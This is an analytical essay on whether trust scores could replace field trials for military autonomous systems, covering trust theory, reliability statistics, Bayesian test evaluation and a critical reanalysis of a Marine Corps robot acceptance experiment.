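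Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, give a reason to think that even an accurate score built from many trials would fall short. They distinguish trust that depends only on judging something to be predictable or reliable from a deeper trust that depends on understanding it. In slides on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these thin and thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what the trustee will do, and it works only in familiar situations. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle. They need thick trust in one another, which means knowing why a comrade acts, because no training can cover every situation in a battle. Konaev and colleagues, by contrast, define trust as essentially confidence in a system's reliability and its ability to do defined tasks.

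Roff and Danks discuss weapons that select and attack targets without an operator, respond to changes around them and plan beyond the immediate goal. They think such weapons probably belong to the near future. Unlike a rifle, such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar situation, and it lacks the human beliefs and desires that soldiers use to predict what a comrade will do. They conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy means less trust. In *Finding Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies*, Danks makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose flexibility makes them both valuable and hard to trust.

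The objection applies to any score calculated from a system's trial record, however refined the score is. Two driverless trucks might each have stopped at every obstacle in 500 trials while following different rules. Truck A stops unless its sensors show a clear road, whereas Truck B stops only if its software recognises something solid. The two rules always gave the same result on the test course. Then, on a real route, an enemy waits for the lead truck to pass and throws a mine wrapped in camouflage netting onto the road. Truck A stops, but Truck B recognises nothing solid and drives over the mine. Any score calculated from their trial records would have been the same for both trucks, and another 5,000 trials on the same course would not have revealed the difference, although a soldier who knew the two rules could have predicted it.

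The example also suggests that soldiers may need less than Roff and Danks think, because a soldier in it needs to know only one rule about stopping. Roff and Danks hold that warfighters need something like interpersonal trust, grounded in the machine's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their objection is hardest to answer for software that has learned from data, because such software may not follow any rule simple enough to teach.

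Their claim that more autonomy brings less trust is also doubtful as a prediction of how much people will trust these systems. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems. The claim is easier to defend if it is about how much trust from soldiers would be justified.

Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers have no way to develop the deeper kind of trust under current practice. They suggest three changes, and think that armed forces may need all of them. Some soldiers could become specialist handlers, like those who work with military dogs. Whole units could train with the weapon from boot camp or take it on low-stakes missions. And the forces could change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. The first two changes would give soldiers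 more experience with the machine instead of replacing that experience. For the rest of the unit, a handler is also a kind of substitute for experience, and can answer questions about situations that have never come up, which no score can do.

### Reliance within stated conditions

One reply is that adopting a machine only requires somebody to decide whether to permit a particular use, not to trust the machine as they would a comrade. The best basis for this reply is Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, argues that the word "trust" hides several different needs. A commander or an acquisition official needs *assurance*, which is enough justified confidence to authorise a system's use in specified contexts. An operator needs to rely on the system appropriately from one moment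 to the next.

Officials would rely on an *assurance case*, a set of explicit arguments that link claims about the system to evidence. For the convoy, one claim might be that the trucks stop for obstacles on dry, paved roads in daylight. The evidence would be trials on such roads and an argument that the trials resemble the routes the company will drive. A commander could then approve the trucks for those roads without understanding their software, just as a lorry driver can obey a bridge's weight limit without knowing how an engineer calculated it.

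This is a good reply for a large class of machines, and it fits official policy. CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, gives "justified confidence" as the goal for both warfighters and commanders in *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024). In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) report that reliability and predictability are sufficient if people regard such weapons as tools, but not if they regard them as moral agents. The reply also implies a different kind of score. A commander would need something like a permit that lists the conditions in which the machine may be used, and a total of 240 out of 300 doesn't provide that.

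The permit is useful only if its conditions cover what matters and soldiers can tell when they no longer hold. Soldiers can see whether a road is wet, but nobody can check in advance that a route contains no unfamiliar kind of obstacle, and an enemy has good reason to put one there. The mine in the netting lay on a dry, paved road in daylight, so Truck B was within its permit when it drove over the mine. Cools and Maathuis conclude that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in military operations, because the weapons' subsystems interact unpredictably and unexpected situations arise. They add that AI systems may struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for.

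A machine might instead warn its users when it has reached its limits. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that scores each of its decisions for clarity, completeness and confidence, and calls in a person if the score falls below a threshold. In one example, a score of 0.82 is high enough for the software to proceed alone. Because such a score changes with the situation, it avoids one of HAL's main weaknesses. But it helps only if the software's confidence drops when something unfamiliar appears, and Truck B could have had a high score as it drove over the netting.

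The freer a machine is to make its own plans, the more situations a permit has to cover. The reply is therefore strongest for a truck on a fixed route and weakest for the weapons that Roff and Danks have in mind.

It also leaves the operator's problem largely unsolved. Tate counts a system as trustworthy only if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly, and warns that giving them data doesn't automatically produce appropriate trust. He cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. Researchers blamed the difference on doctors behaving differently when they knew they were in an experiment. An official who read accurate results from those experiments could still have misjudged what the software would achieve in a hospital.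 Tate writes that operators need a well-designed interface, training and familiarisation as well as test evidence. It is hard to see how soldiers could become familiar with a machine without using it.

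## How many field trials a score could replace

A trust score can reduce testing only if it contains information about how the machine performs, regardless of how it affects soldiers' willingness to use the machine. Trials are a convenient unit for measuring that information. If testers need 299 successful trials to vouch for a convoy truck without the score and 199 with it, the score replaces 100 trials.

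### Trials without a failure

Suppose a truck handles an obstacle correctly with probability p, and no trial affects any other. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least p need a run so long that a truck no better than p would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing it:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For a success rate of 99 percent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. If they allow one failure, or accept 80 percent confidence, the numbers change as follows:

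| Success rate to show | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure | 80% confidence, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 16 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 161 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,609 |

Cutting the acceptable failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials, so small tests show little about reliability. Even if each of the nine team-days in Anderson and Mun's field test had been a failure-free mission, the test would have shown only that the success rate was at least about 72 percent. The two imaginary trucks that stopped at every obstacle in 500 trials would each have shown a success rate of at least 99.4 percent, but only for obstacles like those on the test course.

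Driving is continuous, so testers often count miles instead of trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the equivalent rule from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. The required distance without a failure is −ln(0.05), about 3, divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. To show fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles, a truck would have to drive about 3,000 miles without a failure.

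Such tests also reject many good machines. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test planning, describes an imaginary drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. Its testers fly it for 300 hours and accept it if it fails no more than once, which gives 80 percent confidence that it meets the requirement. A drone that averaged 200 hours would still fail this test 44 percent of the time.

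### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

The formula assumes that trials are independent. If a team runs ten trials a day for 30 days, and the weather determines whether all ten succeed or all ten fail, the 300 results amount to only 30 independent trials. These are enough to show a success rate of about 90 percent, instead of the 99 percent that 300 independent trials would show.

Doubt about whether trials are independent can reduce confidence, not just slow its growth. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify in a failure rate of at most 1 percent. When they allowed for successes coming in streaks, this confidence first rose with more failure-free trials and then fell, because a very long run of successes may mean only that conditions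 have stayed easy.

The success rate must also stay the same. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption. They also distinguish tests meant to find faults, which can use whatever situations seem most likely to cause trouble, from tests meant to estimate reliability, which need situations in the proportions that users will meet, or at least a record of those proportions. Field trials at the edges of a system's range, which the Defense Science Board recommended, are therefore useful for finding faults, but testers can't simply put the results into the formula.

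### Giving credit for earlier tests

Bayesian statistics offers a way to count evidence from before the current test. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it with each result. For trials that either succeed or fail, the usual choice is a beta distribution. Starting from a uniform prior, in which every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, s successes and f failures give the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). After n successes and no failures, the probability that the true rate exceeds p is:

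1 − pⁿ⁺¹

For a 95 percent probability that the rate exceeds 99 percent, n has to be 298. That is one fewer than the earlier formula requires, because the uniform prior has the effect of one extra success.

Suppose the trucks had already passed 100 tests without a failure. If those tests count in full, the unit needs 198 more. If they count at one fifth, because they took place in different conditions, they replace 20 trials and the unit needs 278 more. In general, m failure-free tests with a weight of w replace w × m new ones.

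Earlier evidence can also increase the number of trials needed. If one of those 100 tests had failed and all 100 counted in full, the unit would need 372 new trials without a failure, 74 more than with no earlier evidence. A score that accurately reflects earlier failures may therefore replace no trials, though it is still useful.

The number of field trials a score could replace depends on how many trials it summarises and how relevant they are. A single total such as 240, even on an odds-based scale, shows neither. A score that only repeats the results of earlier tests adds nothing for evaluators who already have those results, and if they use both, they count the same trials twice.

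Evidence from earlier tests can make a reliability estimate more precise. As Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues report in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, the US Army tested several versions of its Stryker armoured vehicle in 2003. In operational testing, where soldiers used the vehicles under realistic conditions, the commander's version drove 8,494 miles with one breakdown serious enough to abort a mission. From that alone, its average distance between such breakdowns could have been anything from 1,525 to 335,495 miles. When Dickinson and colleagues added data from engineers' earlier tests and from the other versions, the range narrowed to 1,291–5,346 miles.

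The medical evacuation version had no breakdowns in 1,967 miles and no data from the earlier tests, so its estimate came largely from vehicles built on the same chassis. Relying on similar vehicles is a statistical counterpart of category-based trust, and the estimated range was correspondingly wide, from 751 to 7,245 miles.

### Who has to justify the discount

The weight of one fifth is a judgement. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) illustrate such a choice in *Bayesian Reliability* with invented data for a bomb. They count 17 earlier tests as 7 because the tests were only partly realistic. In another version, they count 17 less relevant tests as 3. They also chose these weights by judgement, but note that more complex models can estimate a weight from the data.

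*A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* (Griffiths and Thompson, 2014) describes a similar choice that Army evaluators made for a real missile. An earlier model had succeeded in 116 of 124 trials. Only the payload had changed in the new model, but the evaluators had not yet tested that payload, so they counted the 124 trials as about 16. They then added results from three rounds of tests on the new missile. The final test would ordinarily have required 20 shots without a failure. With the earlier evidence, the evaluators could accept one failure in the 20, which saved no shots but made the test less likely to reject a good missile.

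Griffiths and Thompson write that the Army's independent evaluators do not trust the developer's expert opinion. The same caution makes sense for trust scores, since a manufacturer or programme office that wants to field a system sooner has a reason to give the score a high weight. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, requires the test plan to state where the prior comes from and how evaluators will use it. It also rules out priors so strong that the new test could hardly change the result. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) combined the Stryker data in several ways, measured how each assumption affected the results, and concluded that the assumptions need careful justification.

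Discounting the earlier evidence gives it less weight but doesn't change the success rate it suggests. If field conditions are known to be harder, evaluators need to lower the expected rate as well. The Strykers drove about 1,470 miles between mission-ending breakdowns in the engineers' tests and about 980 in the soldiers' tests. Dickinson and colleagues write that vehicle programmes typically lose 20 to 50 percent of their reliability when they move from engineers' tests to soldiers' tests. For a device to counter roadside bombs, Griffiths and Thompson allowed for a loss of only 10 percent, the Army evaluators' usual planning figure, and widened the range of uncertainty.

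Software updates make earlier trials less relevant because they can introduce faults that those trials could not have revealed. In a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the US Department of Defense (2024) requires operational testing to keep pace with changes to the AI model and to continue after the system enters service. Evaluators would need to reassess a trust score in the same way. They could reasonably give an existing score most of its previous weight after a change to a map display, but they should give it much less after the software that recognises obstacles is retrained.

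An enemy who adapts makes the problem worse by deliberately changing the mix of situations. Suppose a truck fails only at obstacles wrapped in camouflage netting, which make up one in 1,000 obstacles on the test routes. Its success rate there is 99.9 percent. If the enemy learns of the weakness and wraps one obstacle in ten, the rate falls to 90 percent, though the truck hasn't changed. A million earlier trials on the test routes would have made evaluators more confident in the 99.9 percent figure without predicting the drop.

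### Conservative Bayesian inference

A beta prior specifies how likely every possible success rate is, but evaluators rarely know that much. With few or no failures in the data, the details they invent can decide the result. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a stricter method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, for safety-critical software. Evaluators state only the beliefs they can defend, then take the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

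Suppose evaluators are 90 percent sure, before any field trials, that a truck reaches the developers' goal of 99.9 percent success. They want to be 95 percent sure that it reaches at least 99 percent. In the worst case, the truck only just reaches its goal or, if it misses the goal, succeeds just under 99 percent of the time, where the failure is hardest to detect. With θ for the prior confidence, g for the goal and p for the required rate, the confidence after n successes is:

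θgⁿ ÷ [θgⁿ + (1 − θ)pⁿ]

Solving for n gives these results:

| Prior confidence in 99.9% success | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The first formula required 299 trials, but its "95 percent confidence" describes how strict the test is, whereas here the phrase means the probability that the truck is good enough. Strong prior confidence greatly reduces the number of trials needed, while weak prior confidence makes the conservative method require more trials than the ordinary one. But evaluators who were already 95 percent confident that the truck met the goal would need no trials, so an exaggerated score could eliminate the test that would have exposed the exaggeration.

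*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. It calculates how far a car would have to drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as a human driver. The ordinary calculation gives 275 million miles. If assessors were already 90 percent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human, 69 million would be enough. If they were only 10 percent confident of that, they would need 476 million.

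A software change reduces the savings in test miles. Zhao and colleagues supposed that the car had driven the 69 million miles and then received a new software version. If assessors were 99 percent sure that the new version was no worse, it would need another 19 million miles. If they were 80 percent sure, it would need 170 million, more than the original version did. The new version can need so many miles because the assessors' strong belief about the original does not automatically carry over to it.

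A change of season can have a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has handled 1,000 traffic situations in winter without failing, where assessors are 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. The winter record replaces only about 120 summer trials, or 12 percent of the winter total. That is close to the weight the Army's evaluators gave their missile trials, but the two figures come from different methods and the match may be a coincidence. If an enemy were adapting, assessors would find it hard to be even 90 percent sure that next month will be no more dangerous than last month.

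Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simulation, proofs about simple safety subsystems and the record of similar systems. A trust score could serve the same purpose if evaluators knew how reliable earlier machines with the same score had been. For example, if 90 of 100 such machines had reached 99.9 percent success, evaluators would have some basis for 90 percent confidence that the next one would too. But showing that a single machine reaches 99.9 percent takes 2,995 trials without a failure, so only a large body of service records could supply this evidence for many machines.

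Where such records don't exist, the same group of researchers has an alternative that relies less on prior confidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a 2022 proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini to introduce vehicles in stages, in which a small fleet operates briefly and its record justifies somewhat wider use. The transport company could run a few trucks on a quiet supply road before a full convoy. This limits the danger to soldiers while they gain experience, and doesn't replace that experience with a score.

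### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Medical researchers have the same problem when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, for instance, examines whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for worsening disability at two years. It uses four conditions based on work that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989:

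1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers account for the surrogate, the treatment has no further detectable effect on the true outcome.

For a trust score, the treatment could be a software update, and the true outcome would be mission success. The last condition then means that soldiers who know a truck's score would learn nothing more about its chances of success from knowing which software it runs. This condition fails for trucks A and B, which had identical trial records but different rules for stopping, once the enemy uses netting.

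Correlation alone can be badly misleading, as two imaginary robots show:

| | Score before update | Success before | Score after update | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot X | 200 | 80% | 220 | 75% |
| Robot Y | 240 | 90% | 260 | 85% |

Robot Y has the higher score and the higher success rate both before and after the update. The update raised both robots' scores by 20 points but lowered both success rates. Across all four pairs of numbers, the correlation between score and success is still 0.6, which many researchers would consider encouraging. A commander could use the score to choose between X and Y, but an acquisition office that used it to decide whether to install the update would make the wrong decision.

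Few surrogates meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and the *CONSORT-Surrogate* guidelines for reporting clinical trials describe his criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. Small studies may also seem to meet the fourth condition only because they have too little data to detect a remaining effect. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* therefore supplements Prentice's approach with one that combines many trials. For trust scores, this would mean checking across many updates whether those that raised the score most also improved performance most. This is a more realistic goal, and it would catch the problem with robots X and Y.

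### Data that would validate a trust score

Validation would need many machines, with several software versions of each. Evaluators would have to finalize every score before the missions began, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the results. Units would log every mission, including the conditions, the software version and any moment when a person took over. They would also have to log the missions on which commanders left the machine behind, or the record would cover mostly easy missions.

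The log also has to distinguish between kinds of failure, such as braking for a shadow and driving over a mine. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, software that had failed once needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain the assessors' confidence when the assessors took the type of failure into account as when they didn't.

Evaluators could then compare the score's predictions with results from missions in units and places that weren't used to build it. Suppose the score predicts that one group of machines will fail on 4.8 percent of missions and another on 1.2 percent. In 300 missions each, the first group should fail about 14 times and the second about 4. If both fail about 9 times, the score isn't separating good machines from bad ones. If they fail 28 and 8 times, the score ranks them correctly but predicts only about half the failures in each group.

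## The Marine Corps classroom and field experiment

Anderson and Mun have published results from one experiment, in which Marine bomb-disposal technicians judged three robots. One group read the manufacturers' information about the robots, another read the same facts arranged under the HAL headings, and six months later a third group spent 12 days with the robots. No participant saw a numerical score, so the experiment can't show whether a score makes technicians more willing to use a robot. It does allow a comparison between the effects of rearranging the facts and of using the robots. Anderson and Mun printed every participant's answers in their October 2019 technical report, so anyone can check the results.

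### How the experiment worked

The data came from a Defense Department evaluation of robots for a new mission on contested coasts, and Anderson and Mun did not control how many people took part. In slides from May 2021, they identify the machines as the SRS Fusion, which an operator controls directly; Sonar EMILY, a remote-controlled unmanned boat; and the Sea Ox, which is autonomous.

In the classroom phase, two groups from one unit attended separate one-hour sessions on the same morning. Both heard the same briefing about the mission. The first group (23 people) then received information about the machines as the vendors had supplied it, while the second (20 people) received it under headings for hardware, algorithms and links. Anderson and Mun call these conditions "Less Info" and "More Info", but the names are misleading. According to their article in DAU's journal, both groups received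 the same information and only its arrangement differed.

Each technician filled in two paper questionnaires, the one about the risks of 14 possible losses and another based on the technology acceptance model. The second had 11 statements about each machine, and technicians rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Four statements concerned the machine's usefulness, four its ease of use, and two whether the technician would use or recommend it. The last concerned past exposure to the technology, which does not measure acceptance, so the averages below exclude it.

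Fifteen technicians from the same unit took part in the field phase, in three teams of five. They trained on all three machines for three days. Each team then had the machines for three 24-hour periods, which made nine days of testing. Observers from another unit joined them. The day after testing ended, everyone answered the same two questionnaires on a scale of 0 to 100, and a third about usability. Anderson and Mun converted the scores from the first two to a scale of 1 to 5.

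### Rearranging the facts made little difference

Anderson and Mun used Hotelling's T² test to compare the groups on all 11 answers about a machine together. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups held the same opinions on average.

| Groups compared | Direct | Remote | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet and HAL | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
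| Datasheet and field | 0.0000 | 0.0144 | 0.0793 |
| HAL and field | 0.0000 | 0.1215 | 0.3232 |

A p-value printed as 0.0000 is less than 0.00005. The two classroom groups did not differ reliably in their opinion of any machine or in their ratings of the 14 losses (p = 0.59). They also had similar jobs and lengths of service (p = 0.45), so there is no sign that the groups started out very different.

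The p-values don't show which group thought more of a machine. The raw answers give these averages for the ten acceptance questions:

| Machine | Datasheet group (23) | HAL group (20) | Field group (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.61 | 3.45 | 4.72 |
| Remote | 3.43 | 3.70 | 4.01 |
| Autonomous | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.51 |

The HAL group rated the directly controlled machine slightly lower than the datasheet group did, and the other two slightly higher. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, but with so few people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. For the remote-controlled machine, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the HAL headings runs from a loss of 0.04 points to a gain of 0.57.

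The best evidence for the headings comes from a few individual questions. The HAL group averaged 3.85 and the datasheet group 3.17 when asked whether the autonomous machine would make them more effective on the mission (p = 0.01). The HAL group also rated the remote-controlled machine higher for effectiveness (p = 0.03) and overall usefulness (p = 0.02). With 30 acceptance questions, one or two such results would be likely by chance, and none of the three remains significant after correction for that many tests. Anderson and Mun report p-values half as large for the two questions about the remote-controlled machine, apparently because they used one-sided tests, although they had stated two-sided hypotheses. In their 2021 slides they again report a benefit on two usefulness questions about that machine, but they count any p-value below 0.10 as significant.

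Even if the effect is real, it may not be good. After using the autonomous machine, the field group rated the machine's effect on their performance at 3.26, much closer to the datasheet group's answer than to the HAL group's. The headings may have made readers more optimistic about the machine than the people who had used it.

### What 12 days of use changed

Using the machines had by far its largest effect on opinions of the directly controlled one, which the field group rated on average more than a point higher than either classroom group did. Anderson and Mun also compared the three groups on each of the 33 statements separately, and 16 comparisons gave p-values below 0.05. Ten concerned the directly controlled machine, four the remote-controlled one and two the autonomous one. Only the ten results for the directly controlled machine remain significant after a simple correction for 33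 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0015.

This is the experiment's firmest result, and it makes another finding puzzling. They report that a Bonferroni test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, detected no difference between any of the groups. But their t-tests give p-values below 0.00005 for eight of the 11 questions about the directly controlled machine, and these would easily remain significant after a correction for all 11.

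For the autonomous machine the overall average hardly moved, partly because some answers rose while others fell:

| Autonomous machine | Datasheet group | HAL group | Field group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.57 | 3.75 | 3.37 |
| Ease of use | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.89 |
| Would use or recommend it | 3.33 | 3.43 | 3.00 |

The field group found the machine easier to use but less useful than the readers expected, and they were less inclined to use it. Each of these differences could be due to chance. They still illustrate how a single average for acceptance can mislead, because a machine that is easy to use but not very useful could get the same average as one that is useful but awkward to operate.

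The field group also disagreed far more about the autonomous machine. Individual averages ranged from 1.8 to 4.8, compared with 2.9 to 4.5 in the HAL group, and the standard deviation was about twice as large (0.98 against 0.45). Twelve days with the machine seem to have won some people over and put others off. Hotelling's test compares averages, so it can't detect this kind of change. It also assumes that answers vary equally in both groups, and here they did not.

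The different scales probably do not explain these results. Anderson and Mun turned scores of up to 20 into a 1, scores from 21 to 40 into a 2, and so on. A linear conversion, with 0 becoming 1 and 100 becoming 5, gives averages of 4.65, 4.02 and 3.59 for the field group, close to the originals.

Answers to the questionnaire about losses also suggest what the technicians learned. Both classroom groups rated the risk from losing navigation at about 4.0, and the field group rated it at 4.8. For losing the ability to store data, the ratings were 3.2 in the datasheet group, 3.1 in the HAL group and 4.1 in the field group. The average for the four hardware losses, such as speed and endurance, was 3.2 in both classroom groups and 2.8 in the field group. These differences are among the largest in 14 questions, so they call for some caution, but they are what a substitute for experience would have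 to convey. The HAL headings drew readers' attention to hardware, algorithms and links but did not show that losing data storage would matter more on this mission than they thought.

### Why the missing differences do not show a match

The Hotelling results could be read as supporting the proposal. For the remote-controlled machine, the datasheet group differed from the field group at the 5 percent threshold, but the HAL group did not. For the autonomous machine, the HAL group was also harder to distinguish from the field group than the datasheet group was. Anderson and Mun describe a trend in this direction. Perhaps the headings gave readers some of the opinions they would have formed by using the machines.

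The averages for the remote-controlled machine fit this idea. The datasheet group averaged 3.43 and the field group, which had used the machine, averaged 4.01. The HAL group's 3.70 is nearly halfway between them. But the averages for the other two machines don't fit. For the directly controlled machine, the HAL group's average was further from the field group's than the datasheet group's was. The same was true for the autonomous machine, where the HAL group's average was slightly above the datasheet group's and the field group's was slightly below it.

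A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't show that two groups agree. It may only mean that the groups are small or their answers vary widely. The field group's average for the remote-controlled machine was 0.31 points above the HAL group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 below to 0.82 above. For the autonomous machine it was 0.14 points lower, with an interval from 0.65 below to 0.36 above. To claim a match, Anderson and Mun would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap they would treat as unimportant and then show that the real gap was smaller. If they had chosen half a point, which is generous on a five-point scale, neither comparison would have shown a match.

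The datasheet group did not differ from the field group on the autonomous machine at the 5 percent threshold either. If the lack of a significant difference were enough to make something a substitute for experience, the vendor's datasheet would also qualify, and HAL would be unnecessary.

### The teams reached different verdicts

Anderson and Mun write that 15 people took part in the field phase, but their tables contain 19 rows of answers. The other four belong to the observers. Leaving them out changes the averages to 4.73 for the directly controlled machine, 3.82 for the remote-controlled one and 3.65 for the autonomous one. The last figure is identical to the HAL group's, which looks like excellent news for HAL until one separates the teams:

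| | Direct | Remote | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4.52 | 2.72 | 4.08 |
| Team B | 4.82 | 4.46 | 3.56 |
| Team C | 4.84 | 4.28 | 3.30 |
| Observers | 4.68 | 4.70 | 2.98 |

All five members of Team A thought more highly of the autonomous machine than of the remote-controlled one, while 13 of the other 14 people thought the opposite. Team A evidently had a different experience from the rest. Anderson and Mun mention different days, different diving conditions and possibly slightly different machine configurations, but they publish no log of what each team's machines did. Perhaps the remote-controlled boat performed badly on Team A's days.

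People who watch the same robot get stuck on the same afternoon do not form independent opinions, so the field group's 19 questionnaires are closer to three or four separate experiences. This weakens every comparison with that group. The confidence intervals above are too narrow because they treat everyone as independent. The result for the directly controlled machine is more reliable, since all three teams and the observers liked it.

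The experiment also makes it harder to treat experience as the standard a trust score should meet. If the Marine Corps had sent only Team A into the field, the team's report on the remote-controlled boat would have been damning, and a score based on that report would have misled everyone else because Team A had bad luck. The technicians in Anderson and Mun's early interviews gave a team's opinion as much weight as their own experience, but in this experiment, teams from one unit formed nearly opposite opinions of the same two machines within 12 days.

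Anderson and Mun tried to account for differences between users with an analysis that sorts people into blocks. The technical report describes the blocks as the three teams. The journal article describes them as people with and without experience of similar technology, and concludes that such experience made no difference. But the table lists 18 degrees of freedom for the blocks, one fewer than the 19 people, so each person must have been a separate block. The analysis therefore compared individuals, not teams or levels of experience, and the conclusion about experience has no support.

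Anderson and Mun also measured how far people agreed with one another, using an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean hardly any. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 in the classroom and from 0.22 to 0.69 in the field. Because nearly all the values were statistically distinguishable from zero, they call the data reliable and valid, and argue that hands-on testing made the data more valid. But the field group's correlation for acceptance of the autonomous machine was 0.22, which is low even though it is distinguishable from zero. Agreement also doesn't show that the data are valid, since everyone on a team can make the same mistake.

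The highest agreement values partly reflect how the questionnaires work. For the directly controlled machine, 14 of the 19 people answered 0 to the statement about past exposure, while most gave high marks for everything else. The calculation counts this shared pattern as agreement. The usability questionnaire alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so people who like a machine alternate between high and low marks, which also raises the agreement value.

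### Opinions under ideal conditions

Before the field group answered the acceptance questions, the organisers told them to judge each machine's potential under ideal conditions and to "disregard technical failures". In their journal article, Anderson and Mun describe the procedure but do not mention this instruction. The instruction matters because much of what people learn by using a machine is how it fails, so the field group's acceptance scores come from people who had been told to set aside part of their experience.

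The instruction was sensible because the three machines were at different stages of development, and the organisers did not want an unfinished prototype to count against the whole idea. They used the third questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, to ask about the machines as they then were, including their failures. The average scores out of 100 were 77 for the directly controlled machine, 63 for the remote-controlled one and 42 for the autonomous one.

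Two similar questions suggest how much the instruction may have changed the answers. One, asked under ideal conditions, was whether the person would use the machine if given the chance. The other, asked about the machine in its current state, was whether the person would like to use it frequently. On the five-point scale, the field group answered as follows:

| Machine | Would use it, ideal conditions | Would like to use it frequently, current state |
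|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Remote | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Autonomous | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The wording differs, so the autonomous machine's failures may not explain all of its drop. But there was no drop for the directly controlled machine, which suggests that the wording is not the main cause. A commander deciding whether to take the autonomous machine on a mission next week would need the lower number. The classroom groups never answered the usability questions, so it is unknown whether the datasheet or the HAL headings gave a better idea of the machines' condition.

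In the journal article, Anderson and Mun's table gives an F value of 5.67 for the difference in usability scores between the three machines, but the printed number has probably lost its first digit. F is the variation between machines divided by the variation left unexplained. The table lists these as 5,684.98 and 159.40, which makes F about 35.7. The reported p-value of 0.0000 fits this larger F, whereas an F of 5.67 would have given about 0.007. The correction strengthens their finding that users saw the three machines differently.

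The experiment doesn't show that autonomy caused the difference. There was only one machine at each level of control, and the machines also differed in design and maturity. Everyone in the classroom heard about them in the same order, with the autonomous one last, so tiredness or comparison with the earlier machines could have affected the answers. The raw tables list a form number from 1 to 3 for each classroom participant, which Anderson and Mun do not explain. The forms may have put the questions in different orders, but the order of the briefing stayed the same.

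### The attempt to predict usability

Anderson and Mun tested whether answers from the classroom predicted what users would think after months of waiting and 12 days of testing. If the answers did, the Defense Department could run fewer field trials. They used regression, which finds the formula that best fits one set of numbers to another. In the example they print, they used the datasheet group's 11 answers about the directly controlled machine to predict the field group's usability scores for it.

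The formula accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.73), which sounds impressive. But it had 11 predictors and only 19 rows of data. With that many predictors, a formula can fit almost anything. Purely random predictors would give an average R² of 11 ÷ 18, or 0.61. The usual adjustment for the number of predictors is:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of rows and k is the number of predictors. The result is 1 − 0.27 × 18 ÷ 7, or about 0.30. The p-value for the whole formula was 0.25, so there was no good evidence that the formula predicted anything.

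It could hardly have done so, because each of the 19 rows paired one technician's opinion of a datasheet with a different technician's opinion after field testing. Sorting either list differently would have produced a different formula. The datasheet group had 23 members, so the calculation must have omitted four. Two predictors had p-values below 0.05, which can only be a coincidence when the rows are paired this way.

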